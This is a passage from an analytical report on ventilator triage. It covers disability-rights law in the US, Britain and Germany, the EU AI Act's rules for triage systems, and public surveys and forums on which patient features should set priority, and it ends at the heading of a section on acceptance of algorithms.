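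Li and colleagues also tested the policy without assuming that everyone without a ventilator dies. With daily reallocation, the learned policy's lead over a lottery was almost 8 points when all patients without a ventilator died, but only about 2 when one in ten did. In each of these tests, they gave every patient the same risk of dying without a ventilator, so the results cannot show whether the policy finds patients like B, whom a ventilator would help most.

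## Disability-rights complaints, court rulings and legislation

In 2020, disabled people in the United States, Britain and Germany took or threatened legal action over how hospitals would choose between patients. They raised five objections, any of which could be accepted without the others. They objected that a protocol might exclude everyone with a certain diagnosis, treat a disabled person's life as worth less, count the years a patient would live after leaving hospital, mistake a lifelong impairment for a new illness, or let a hospital take a ventilator that a patient had brought from home.

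### Diagnosis and quality of life

Most American hospitals receive money from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) through public insurance, so they must obey section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans discrimination against disabled people. HHS's proposed regulation *Discrimination on the Basis of Disability in Health and Human Service Programs* (2023) states that many protocols had excluded whole groups of disabled people who could have benefited from intensive care. In Canada, Ontario's 2006 protocol also excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, some of whom have healthy lungs and kidneys.

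Drafters can reply that a list is quick to use and treats everyone with the same condition alike, while individual estimates leave room for a doctor's prejudices. The Boston hospitals provide some evidence for this, since they gave the maximum penalty more often after doctors switched from scoring chronic illnesses to estimating life expectancy.

Excluding patients by diagnosis is fast and consistent, but that justifies excluding only those whom intensive care almost never saves, and few diagnoses are that hopeless. *Frailty Triage* cites a European study of patients over 80 who entered intensive care as emergencies. Among those at level 8 of the Clinical Frailty Scale, which implies a life expectancy below six months, 40% lived for at least 30 days.

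HHS says a doctor would probably violate section 504 if she refused a ventilator to a man with Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia because she expected his quality of life to be poor even if he recovered. A formula that maximises quality-adjusted life years can have the same effect, because it ranks a wheelchair user below an otherwise identical patient who can walk.

The best defence of counting quality of life comes from organ transplantation. Almost all health systems refuse organs to people in a persistent vegetative state, even if they are otherwise good candidates, and many people think this is right. *Frailty Triage* argues that a system that gave them organs would consider only equality and ignore benefit. However, these patients may never regain consciousness, and the same article suggests that mild frailty should not exclude anyone from intensive care. People who accept the transplant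 example can still disagree about how severe an impairment must be before it affects priority, and about who should decide.

### Years of survival

HHS also objects to ranking patients by long-term survival. Its officials argue that how long someone will live after leaving hospital has little to do with whether a ventilator will work now, or with a shortage that may last only weeks. They add that ranking patients this way may screen out people whose disabilities shorten their lives.

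This argument assumes that a ventilator's purpose is to get a patient through the present illness. If the purpose is also to give people more life, survival after discharge matters a great deal. *Frailty Triage* compares a patient who might live 40 years after Covid-19 with one who would die within months anyway, and points out that people care about such differences when they choose treatments for themselves. HHS's position is therefore a value judgment, and so is the Pittsburgh policy's use of life expectancy.

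In the earlier example, Beryl does not get the ventilator under the Pittsburgh policy because heart failure shortens her life expectancy, which adds 2 points to her score. Heart failure can count as a disability under American law. If the hospital stopped counting life expectancy, Beryl would have 1 point and Alan 3, and she would get the ventilator. The hospital would then favour the patient with less organ failure, but probably save fewer years of life.

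Doctors may also predict a patient's remaining years badly. According to a review of studies cited in *Frailty Triage*, only frail people over 85 have a life expectancy below five years, and only those over 100 have one below a year. A doctor who gave a 75-year-old the Pittsburgh penalty for frailty alone would often be wrong. This is a good argument against using frailty to estimate remaining years, but doctors can predict an early death from some advanced cancers with more confidence.

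A broader objection, which *Frailty Triage* traces to the philosopher John Harris, is that triage makes people in poor health suffer twice, because they are already ill or disabled and then get lower priority for treatment as a result. But this objection applies to any ranking by chance of survival, and more people die without such rankings. In the Boston simulation of a small shortage, 15 more people died under a lottery than under the hospitals' score. Some of them might have been disabled people with good prospects.

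Disabled people can reply that equal chances are worth having even if fewer lives are saved, much as Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. But HHS officials say that section 504 does not require any particular method of allocation, and they accept predictions of short-term survival if the measurements are valid for disabled patients.

### When a score misreads an impairment

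SOFA includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. Suppose a man with cerebral palsy has never been able to speak or to move when asked. On an ordinary day he opens his eyes, makes no sound and pulls his hand away from a pinch. He scores 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, which SOFA converts into 3 points for brain failure, although his brain has not changed.

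If a man's usual condition adds 3 points to his score and his other organs add 5, his total is 8 instead of 5. In Ontario, this would move him from red to yellow, and in Pittsburgh it would raise his points for organ failure from 1 to 2. HHS warns about this error and says that section 504 might require hospitals to adjust the score. A doctor could, for example, count only changes from the man's usual condition.

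Adjusting a patient's score for existing impairments takes time, and staff may have to rely on relatives to describe how the patient normally behaves. It also gives a doctor who wants a ventilator for her own patient another chance to alter the score. But an adjusted score should predict death better, so even someone who cares only about saving lives has reason to use it. Adjustment is harder to justify when the existing impairment also makes death more likely, as weak breathing muscles can, because removing those points would conceal a real risk.

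### A patient's own ventilator

Some disabled people use a ventilator at home for years. Under New York's guidelines, they could lose it to another patient if they went to an acute care hospital. The usual arguments for sharing scarce public resources seem weaker when the patient brought the ventilator from home. In Taurek's example, a man who owns a scarce drug may use it to save himself.

The best reply is that patients with equal needs should have equal chances, whoever owns the equipment. A new patient with a better chance of survival could die because someone else's insurer had bought a ventilator years earlier. But few ventilators in a surge would come from patients' homes, and many home machines are unsuitable for severe lung failure. A hospital would therefore save few lives by taking them, and would frighten many people. It is harder to decide what should happen if a home user gets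 worse and needs one of the hospital's own machines, because owning a ventilator gives her no obvious claim to the hospital's.

Time limits can also put disabled patients at a disadvantage. HHS notes that some may take longer to respond to a ventilator, and that a hospital may have to give them a longer trial unless the extension would fundamentally change it. Each extra day delays treatment for the next patient waiting.

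### The American complaints of 2020

Advocacy groups began filing complaints with HHS's Office for Civil Rights in March 2020. One concerned an Alabama plan from 2010 that allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. Alabama told the office that it had already replaced the plan. On 8 April, the state agreed to remove the old version from its websites and not to single out disabilities in this way again.

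Tennessee reached a resolution in June. Under it, the state replaced exclusions by diagnosis with individual assessments, told hospitals to adjust the SOFA score when a disability would distort it, and protected ventilators that patients brought from home. Utah reached a resolution in August, and in its revised plan the state stopped counting long-term life expectancy and told staff not to pressure patients into giving up life-sustaining treatment. HHS also lists resolutions with North Carolina, Arizona and several groups of Texas hospitals.

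These cases ended in agreements, so no judge decided whether the original plans were legal. American courts had already disagreed about how far section 504 applies to medical decisions. In *United States v. University Hospital*, a case about infants with birth defects, a federal appeals court doubted that the law's wording suited the "comparatively fluid context of medical treatment decisions". Some later courts took this to mean that section 504 does not cover such decisions.

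HHS reads the ruling more narrowly. Discrimination is hard to identify when a patient wants treatment for the disability itself, because there may be no similar patient without the disability. But if a woman with cerebral palsy needs a ventilator for pneumonia, doctors can compare her with a pneumonia patient who does not have cerebral palsy.

The department turned this view into a regulation, which took effect on 8 July 2024. Hospitals may not refuse treatment because of stereotypes or a belief that a disabled person will burden others or that a disabled life is worth less. The ban also applies under crisis standards of care. Doctors may still refuse treatment that is not clinically appropriate, such as heart surgery for someone who is exceedingly unlikely to survive it.

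HHS's final regulation, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), also addresses the claim that treating a disabled patient would be a "suboptimal use" of resources. Officials wrote that refusing treatment for this reason would probably be illegal if the hospital would not make the same judgment about a similarly situated patient without a disability. But defenders of counting life expectancy can argue that a patient with two years to live and one with 40 are not similarly situated. The rule does not explicitly settle that disagreement.

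Seventeen states sued to overturn the regulation in September 2024. In April 2025, *Update on Texas v Kennedy* (2025), from the disability-rights legal group DREDF, still listed ventilator allocation among the challenged provisions. According to The American Journal of Managed Care's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026), the remaining states filed a new complaint in January 2026 that focused on a different provision, which required services for disabled people to be as integrated into the community as appropriate.

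The federal government then stopped defending the integration requirement, and a Texas court struck it down on 23 September 2026. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), a joint statement by seven organisations, says that the order leaves the rest of the regulation in place. The section on medical treatment therefore still applies to triage. How much it protects disabled patients will depend partly on enforcement, which may be weak under a government that abandoned another part of the regulation.

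### NICE's frailty guideline

The dispute in Britain ended within days. On 20 March 2020, the health guidance body NICE told English hospitals to assess every adult's frailty on admission. Doctors were to refer patients below frailty level 5 for intensive care if they wanted it. For patients at level 5 or above who might need intensive care, doctors were to discuss with specialists whether it was appropriate. A healthy 30-year-old woman with cerebral palsy who needed help with all her personal care could have been rated level 7.

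Disability groups objected, and solicitors threatened to seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The revision log in NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020) dates the main change to 25 March, but an expert report for the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry gives an earlier date. The log is probably more reliable because NICE used it to record each revision.

After the change, doctors were not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, but to assess them individually. NICE also told doctors to use the scale only as part of a wider assessment, and clarified the instructions again on 31 March.

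*Frailty Triage* defends frailty as a criterion because it reflects the body's reduced ability to survive an illness. A muscle or joint condition can leave someone dependent on others but otherwise robust, so NICE had good reason to exempt stable disabilities. The age limit is harder to justify. In a Canadian study cited in the article, 36% of frail intensive care patients under 65 died within a year, compared with 59% of older frail patients. Frailty therefore indicates a lower risk of death in younger people than in older people, but it still predicts death in the younger group. *Frailty Triage* suggests that NICE reduced one kind of discrimination by introducing another, because doctors would now count frailty against older patients only.

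### Germany's law and its repeal

Germany had no law on triage in 2020, only recommendations from medical societies. People with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected. In December 2021 the court agreed and ordered lawmakers to act without delay. It accepted the chance of surviving the present illness as a criterion, but warned that doctors might automatically associate disability with other illnesses or a poor chance of recovery.

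Germany's parliament passed a law a year later. The Library of Congress's *Germany*, a legal summary, explains that doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years of intensive care experience generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. It also banned doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another, even if the second had a much better chance of survival.

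Fourteen doctors and the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, challenged the law as an unacceptable restriction on their professional freedom. They objected particularly to its ban on reallocation. Some evidence suggests that such bans increase deaths. In Li and colleagues' simulation, daily reallocation improved survival even under a lottery. But under reallocation, disabled patients may lose a ventilator if they improve more slowly than others, and no patient could count on keeping one.

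On 23 September 2025 the court declared the law void. It held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the German constitution gave the power to impose this restriction to the states, not the federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable, and it rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience because they had not described specific treatment decisions. The 2021 ruling stands, so lawmakers must still protect disabled patients.

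The Marburger Bund welcomed the decision, while disability groups wanted a replacement quickly. On 6 November 2025, the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once (*Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). Later that month, the Berlin government promised the state parliament that it would work towards a coordinated rule (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025). In another reply to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, it said that the states and their health ministers were still discussing whether and how to act together. On 22 April 2026, seven months after the decision, disability organisations were still urgently calling for state laws.

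In its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, the German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) calls for each hospital to have a trained representative who would look after disabled patients' interests during triage. It also wants written reasons for each decision, and several people involved in making it, including nurses and doctors who are not treating the patient. Its proposed rules on triage criteria are stricter than those in the law that the Federal Constitutional Court struck down.

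| Question | HHS | German law of 2022 | Deutscher Behindertenrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| May short-term survival count? | Yes, with measurements adjusted for disability where necessary | Yes, and nothing else may | Only to decide whether a patient has a real prospect of survival |
| May years of life after discharge count? | No | No | No |
| May staff take a ventilator from a patient who still benefits from it? | No general ban, but some disabled patients may need a longer trial | No | No |

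The most important difference, shown in the first row, is whether doctors may compare patients' chances of survival. The 2022 law let them give a ventilator to a patient with an 80% chance before one with a 30% chance. The Deutscher Behindertenrat would forbid this if both patients had a real prospect of surviving, because it sees a particular danger of discrimination in such comparisons. It does not say in its paper how a hospital should then choose. A lottery or first come, first served would satisfy its rule, but more people would probably die.

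Doctors and disability groups therefore disagree about more than stereotypes. Even with perfectly unbiased predictions, they would still have to decide how many deaths to accept to give patients equal chances. The constitutional court has not answered that question and has left the states considerable room to answer it differently.

### Rules on algorithms

Disability law applies to a hospital whether a doctor, a printed table or a computer ranks the patients. In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in certain health programmes. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, a regulation HHS published in May 2024, applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patients' care, including printed ones.

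Since 1 May 2025, hospitals covered by section 1557 have had to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A federal court struck down the regulation's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but that ruling did not concern decision tools.

A hospital that fulfills its duty to search for such inputs could still miss some of the problems in triage scores. Race is not an input to SOFA, but the score's creatinine measurement can put Black patients at a disadvantage. A hospital might therefore not identify SOFA as a tool that uses race, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. If the hospital subtracted 2 points from Black patients' scores to correct the error, race would become an input, and the hospital would have to examine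 the correction as a possible source of discrimination.

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". That phrase appears in an entry about emergency calls and ambulance dispatch, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers the allocation of intensive care beds inside a hospital. A triage model could also be high-risk if it is a medical device in a class that needs outside assessment.

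A program that only adds up SOFA points would probably fall outside the Act, because the definition of AI does not cover software that just carries out rules written by people. A model that learned its weights from patient records would normally be covered. Yet both can contain the same value judgment, such as giving priority to patients with the best chance of survival.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. People seriously affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The family of a patient refused a ventilator could use this right to find out what the model predicted and how the hospital used the prediction. But the Act contains no rule on whether hospitals should save the most lives, save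 the most years of life or draw lots.

These duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

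## Surveys and public deliberation: which patients people would put first

Disability law and the EU's AI Act leave hospitals several ways to choose between patients, so officials could ask the people affected which they prefer. Researchers have done this in online surveys and day-long public meetings. They mostly asked which facts about patients should count, rather than who or what should apply the rules.

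### Survival, urgency and the queue

Awad, Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, made the widest comparison. A polling company surveyed 1,000 people in each of Brazil, France, Japan and the United States. Another 7,599 people in 20 countries answered the same questions on the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. The site's visitors are not representative of their countries. Participants rated seven ways of allocating ventilators from 0 to 100. Five used facts about the patient: chance of recovery, age, later quality of life, past help in fighting the virus and possible future help. The other two were a lottery and first come, first served.

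Awad and colleagues counted people as accepting a criterion if they rated it above both the lottery and the queue. Five criteria can form 32 combinations, including none and all. In each national sample, the most common combination was none (23% to 35% of people), followed by all five (12% to 23%). Opinion is "polarized" here in the sense that the two most common combinations are opposites and together account for about half of the sample.

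The word "reject" may suggest a deeper split than the ratings show. Someone who rated the queue 60 and chance of recovery 58 would count as rejecting chance of recovery. In France and Japan, people who rejected it in this sense still rated it above 50 on average. Chance of recovery was the least disputed criterion, but a majority accepted it in only two of the four national samples.

People who did not want to rank patients mostly preferred a queue. In the national samples, first come, first served had average ratings of 50 to 66, compared with 13 to 19 for a lottery. Fallucchi, Faravelli and Quercia (2020), in *Fair allocation of scarce medical resources in the time of COVID-19*, found the same preference among 1,033 Americans. When two patients had equal prospects, most respondents wanted to treat them equally, and 91% of that group chose a queue over a random draw. Persad and colleagues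 prefer lotteries because queues favour the well-off, but few members of the public seem to share that preference.

First come, first served is less popular as a main rule. Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran three online experiments with 1,868 Americans. Each person read about one hospital policy and rated it from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. During a shortage, treating patients in order of arrival scored 3.5, putting those with the best chance of recovery first scored 4.6, and putting the most seriously ill first scored 5.1. In the survey by Fallucchi and colleagues, 59.6% would admit the patient more likely to survive, and 44.7% would admit the patient with more years to live when both were equally likely to survive.

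Many people may therefore want doctors to choose patients by their chance of survival and to break ties by who arrived first. Doctors in Hong Kong do something similar, but they compare years of life before considering order of arrival. New York's guidelines would break ties by lottery, the method people like least.

Doctors and lay people differ over putting the sickest first. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, asked 1,267 people in Switzerland about allocating kidneys, hip replacements and hospital beds in a flu epidemic. For kidneys, 83.8% of lay people thought it fair to put the sickest first, and 69.5% thought a waiting list was fair. Among general practitioners, 74.5% thought it fair to put the sickest first, and slightly more (79.7%) thought it fair to rank patients by prognosis. For hospital beds, doctors' odds of judging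 prognosis a fair criterion were 4.7 times those of lay people, and their odds of judging a waiting list fair were about a fifth of those of lay people.

*The fair allocation of scare medical resources* found that physicians in Jordan were also less likely than lay people to choose "sickest first" as the most important principle. But Buhr, Huynh and colleagues surveyed 1,545 adults, 30% of them health workers, and found that health workers and lay people both supported saving the most lives (*Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation*).

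The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Krütli and colleagues described the sickest as those who need an organ most urgently, and a lay person might assume these patients also gain the most from treatment, as patient B does in the earlier example. Someone who votes for the sickest may therefore want to save the most lives, but a SOFA-based protocol could rank B last.

### Blame and usefulness

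In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 525 people in the UK in June 2020 to propose what doctors should and should not consider. Age, general health and the prospect of recovery each appeared on more than 70% of the lists of relevant facts, and 36% of people mentioned dependents. People most often said doctors should ignore race, followed by gender and economic status.

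Later that year, another 505 people rated 30 such features from −3 (strongly against giving the patient a ventilator) to +3 (strongly in favour). Pregnancy averaged 1.98 and a long wait 1.66. A violent criminal record averaged −0.65, the lowest score, and catching the virus through needless risks averaged −0.41. Both of these averages were close to neutral but significantly below zero. A serious non-violent crime made almost no difference.

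A low chance of survival averaged only −0.21. About half the participants counted it against a patient, but 28% counted it in the patient's favour, perhaps because they felt such a patient was worse off. On average, participants counted a violent past more heavily against a patient than a poor prognosis, although a conviction does not indicate whether a ventilator will work.

Blame may also affect how people prioritise obese patients. Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022), in *Race and resource allocation*, surveyed 2,580 adults in the United States and the UK, about half of whom answered questions on ventilators. When an obese patient and one of healthy weight had the same chance of survival, 41.1% gave the ventilator to the patient of healthy weight, and 45.4% chose to toss a coin. Participants also thought that obese people had more control over their Covid-19 outcomes than men or racial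 minorities did.

People are less keen to favour patients for their usefulness. Buckwalter and Peterson's participants gave ranking patients by what they could contribute to society 2.2 out of 7. About 44% of Fallucchi and colleagues' respondents would favour a nurse from a Covid-19 hospital over an otherwise equal patient. In the UK, about two-thirds of participants thought a health worker who had caught the virus from patients had a stronger claim to treatment, but fewer than half thought so of health workers who did not treat Covid-19. This preference seems to reflect gratitude for taking a risk more than a wish to keep hospitals staffed.

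A SOFA ranking does not take into account crimes, recklessness or gratitude. Many people would call that fair, but those who want such facts to count would see it as a fault.

### Race and other groups at risk

Kappes and colleagues asked participants in the United States to choose between a white patient and a Black patient, and participants in the UK to choose between a white patient and one from an ethnic minority. When the two patients had equal chances of survival, 68.9% of participants chose to toss a coin, 14.8% chose the minority patient and 16.2% chose the white patient. When the minority patient's chance was 10 percentage points lower, 12.4% still chose that patient. In the UK, 22.1% of ethnic minority participants did so, compared with 6.9% of white participants. Kappes and colleagues found no such difference between racial groups in the United States.

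Participants also completed the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire meant to detect covert prejudice. Those who agreed more with its statements were less willing to favour minority patients. But even people with low scores gave race no weight on average when allocating ventilators, so prejudice does not explain the overall result.

In their third experiment, Buckwalter and Peterson asked about a policy instead of two patients. Participants read about a hospital that ranks patients by chance of recovery and finds that this puts one group at a disadvantage. The hospital either keeps the policy or gives the group the same priority as everyone else, which participants are told would mean fewer recoveries in total. The table shows average approval, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

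| Disadvantaged group | Hospital keeps the policy | Hospital gives equal priority |
|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| People with disabilities | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Elderly people | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| People with substance use disorders | 4.7 | 4.4 |

Only the difference for people of colour was statistically significant. Each participant read about one group and one response, so nobody knowingly treated the groups differently. Even so, the results suggest that people's willingness to accept more deaths for the sake of equality depends on who benefits.

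The two surveys seem to conflict, since most participants in Kappes and colleagues' survey chose the patient more likely to survive, regardless of race. This may be because a policy that disadvantages a whole group looks like discrimination, while a choice between two patients looks like a medical decision. Neither survey asked about correcting a score that overstates Black patients' risk, which someone could support just to make the score more accurate.

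### Taking a ventilator away

People are more reluctant to take a ventilator away from a patient than to refuse one to a new patient. In Buckwalter and Peterson's second experiment, ranking patients by chance of recovery scored 4.6 when applied to new patients but 3.9 when it meant taking treatment from someone. Continuing treatment until the patient recovered or died scored 4.5. Fallucchi and colleagues found that 68.7% would admit a patient with Covid-19 ahead of a chronically ill patient who was less likely to survive. Support fell to 54.3% if the chronically ill patient had already been in intensive care for two months.

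A small majority would still reallocate in that case. Most American drafters also accept reallocation, but Germany banned it by law in 2022. Both positions have substantial public support.

### How the questions shape the answers

People's views on age depended heavily on how the survey asked about it. In the first UK survey, 81% of people listed age as relevant, but the instructions had used it as an example. In the second, only 21% counted being older against a patient, and the average response slightly favoured older patients. Participants in *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19* had to divide ventilators among age groups with equally severe symptoms, and they gave more to people under 40 and fewer to people aged 60 or over. Awad and colleagues described age as the years a patient was likely to have left, so their question could not separate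 a preference for youth from a wish to save years of life.

Rating patients one feature at a time also lets people avoid hard choices. In the UK, 37% of respondents counted disability in a patient's favour, 20% counted it against and 43% were neutral. Chan and colleagues warn that the neutral group might still choose the non-disabled patient if they had to pick one, and they cite an earlier forced-choice experiment that found a small preference for non-disabled patients. Surveys that offer a coin toss or a queue also let people avoid choosing between patients, but unlike forced-choice surveys, they show how many people would rather not choose.

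People's answers can change when they imagine themselves in a different position. Buckwalter and Peterson describe research by Huang and colleagues in which people chose between a 25-year-old patient and a 65-year-old who had arrived first. Participants were more willing to favour the younger patient if they had first reasoned as though they did not know who they would be. Taurek's islanders likewise did not know who they would be when they agreed to save the larger group, whereas most survey respondents know their own age and health.

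Online samples bring other problems. Buckwalter and Peterson excluded 418 of their 1,868 participants for failing comprehension checks, and the average age in each experiment was under 40. Black and Hispanic people were under-represented in Kappes and colleagues' American sample. Most of these surveys also took place during the first year of Covid-19, when the news may have influenced the answers.

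The surveys recorded opinions about disabled patients, but they don't show whether disabled people share those opinions. Chan and colleagues matched their sample to the UK population by age and gender, and Kappes and colleagues matched theirs by sex, age, race, income and employment, but neither matched by disability. In the American part of Kappes and colleagues' survey, 12 of 1,296 people gave "disabled" as their employment status. That is too few to analyse, and it leaves out disabled people who work or have retired.

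### Public forums in Maryland

Deliberation gives people information and time before they answer. *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) describes 15 forums held across the state between 2012 and 2014 with 324 participants. Eight were for lay people and seven for health and disaster workers.

Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) later repeated the procedure with 30 people in Texas, in sessions of about seven hours (*Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*). Participants read about a flu pandemic, heard a talk by an expert and discussed six principles in small groups. They then questioned a panel of clinicians, ethicists and disaster experts, and spent the afternoon discussing whether staff should ever move a ventilator from one patient to another. The table shows how often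 310 Maryland participants thought each principle should guide decisions. The remaining participants gave an answer in between or did not answer.

| Principle | Often or always | Never or rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the current illness | 71.0% | 8.1% |
| Longest survival | 56.1% | 16.1% |
| Value to others in the pandemic | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Fewest stages of life so far | 30.0% | 28.1% |
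| First come, first served | 21.0% | 48.1% |
| Lottery | 3.9% | 81.9% |

About 63% of respondents in each state said that staff should sometimes reallocate a ventilator. They were asked only whether any such situation existed, so they could say yes without approving of a general policy.

Maryland participants feared that doctors would be biased and that rich people would cheat, and some wanted firm rules that everyone knew in advance. According to the forum notes, one participant found it "much easier to work with hard numbers" than to make value judgments on the spot. This supports the idea that people would welcome an impersonal rule. Others wanted the rules to change with conditions. Some said prisoners should not have priority, or that people from West Virginia and Pennsylvania should not get Maryland's ventilators.

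The drafters' recommendations matched the results only in part. They recommended saving the most lives and the most years of life, in line with the two most popular principles, and advised caution about reallocation. But for patients with similar prospects, they preferred a lottery to first come, first served, although 82% of participants thought that lotteries should rarely or never decide. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues argue that public opinion varies between groups and over time, so it cannot by itself show what is right.

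These ratings do not show how many people changed their minds. *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation*, which evaluated a discussion of Covid-19 triage protocols, reports that 41 of 46 participants said their views on the protocols' criteria had changed at least somewhat, including 14 who said they had changed totally. People who have just given their time to a discussion may exaggerate its effect on them, and the figures do not show whether participants' views moved closer together.

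Communities can also disagree widely after deliberation. Buckwalter and Peterson report that 83% of forum participants in Howard County, Maryland, thought it often or always acceptable to save the most lives, compared with 33% in East Baltimore, an area with many traditionally Black communities.

### From votes to weights

To rank patients by public preferences, a hospital would need to express those preferences as numbers. Most research on how to do this has been about kidneys. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by Rachel Freedman, Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues, applies the idea to kidney exchange, in which families swap donors when a donor cannot give to their own relative. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the software then picks one without regard to who the patients are.

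Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which facts about patients should matter. They chose three from the answers: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). These make eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Another 289 people then chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

To turn the choices into weights, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of patient *i* a score *s*. The model assumes that

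probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose 80% of people choose X over Y, and 75% choose Y over Z. X's score must then be 4 times Y's, and Y's score 3 times Z's, which makes X's score 12 times Z's. The model therefore predicts that 12/13 of people, or 92%, will choose X over Z. If the actual share is lower, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, and the software finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

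In the kidney study, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient who had five drinks a day scored about 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. The model predicts that 91% of people would choose the 30-year-old who rarely drank over the one who had five drinks a day, but only 60% would choose the 30-year-old who had five drinks a day over the 70-year-old.

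Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, so the software still arranged as many transplants as possible. But in a tie between the young heavy drinker and the older light drinker, the software would always choose the younger patient, although about 40% of people would choose the older one. A weighted lottery like Broome's could use the same scores to give the older patient a 40% chance. The votes cannot show which method is better, because nobody asked participants how their votes should be combined.

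### How stable are the answers?

This method also assumes that people would give the same answers on another day. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues tested this by showing people the same kidney choices in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial pairs, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They were less consistent on choices they found difficult or took longer to make.

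In a large survey, random changes of this kind rarely reverse a clear majority, but they alter the weights. Suppose 80% of people really prefer X to Y, and everyone gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. The survey will then record 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% for X. The ratio of support for X to support for Y falls from 4 to about 2.4, so a rule based on the survey would understate how strongly people favour X. The distortion would be worse for a system that learned one person's preferences from a few answers.

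People's answers can be unstable without being random. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, an experiment in North America and Europe, found that people who rated a procedure as fair also gave more weight, on average, to the facts it relies on when they chose between patients. But choices about who should get a kidney can shift when both patients' profiles show the same predicted chance of survival, even though this gives no reason to prefer either. Survey designers therefore have some influence over the weights.

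### Would public votes make a rule legitimate?

The argument for using public votes is that a triage rule affects everyone and rests on values that medicine cannot settle, so the public should settle them. Krütli and colleagues add that decisions in a democracy will not last unless a majority supports them. People might also see a rule with public support as more legitimate than one written by a few experts.

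But a survey is a poor substitute for a vote. The 289 people in the kidney study had no authority to decide for anyone else, and the patients affected had no chance to take part or object. An elected parliament could give a survey-based rule that authority, but the rule's legitimacy would then come partly from parliament.

Majorities can also outvote the same people every time. If 90% of a state's people thought like the Howard County participants and 10% like those in East Baltimore, about 78% would accept saving the most lives, and East Baltimore's objections would have no effect under majority rule. This would be especially hard to justify if people in East Baltimore also had more chronic illness and expected to rank lower.

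Some public preferences are discriminatory. In Kappes and colleagues' survey, far more people chose the patient of healthy weight than the obese one when their chances were equal, so a tie-break based on the results would put obese patients last. Designers could protect patients by removing body weight, race and criminal records from the list. But they would then be deciding which public preferences count, and they would need reasons that do not depend on the survey.

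Weights also leave out the reasons behind the votes, so a hospital that relied on them would struggle to meet Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.103 whether people ranked the heavy drinker lower because they expected the kidney to fail or because they blamed him for his illness. A hospital could defend the first reason with medical evidence, but many fair-minded people would reject the second.

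Awad and colleagues propose a more modest use of surveys. Officials could use them to learn which criteria need an especially strong public defence, and could follow public preferences when experts see merit in two options and cannot choose. New York could then keep its lottery, but it would have to explain to a sceptical public why drawing lots is fairer than a queue.

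## Experiments on whether people accept an algorithm as the decider

Even if a hospital's rule for ranking patients had broad public support, the hospital would still have to decide who or what applies it. People might accept a decision from a doctor but reject the same decision from a computer, or the other way round. Psychologists mostly study this by giving participants vignettes, which are short invented situations, and asking what they would choose or how they would judge a decision.

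### Aversion and appreciation

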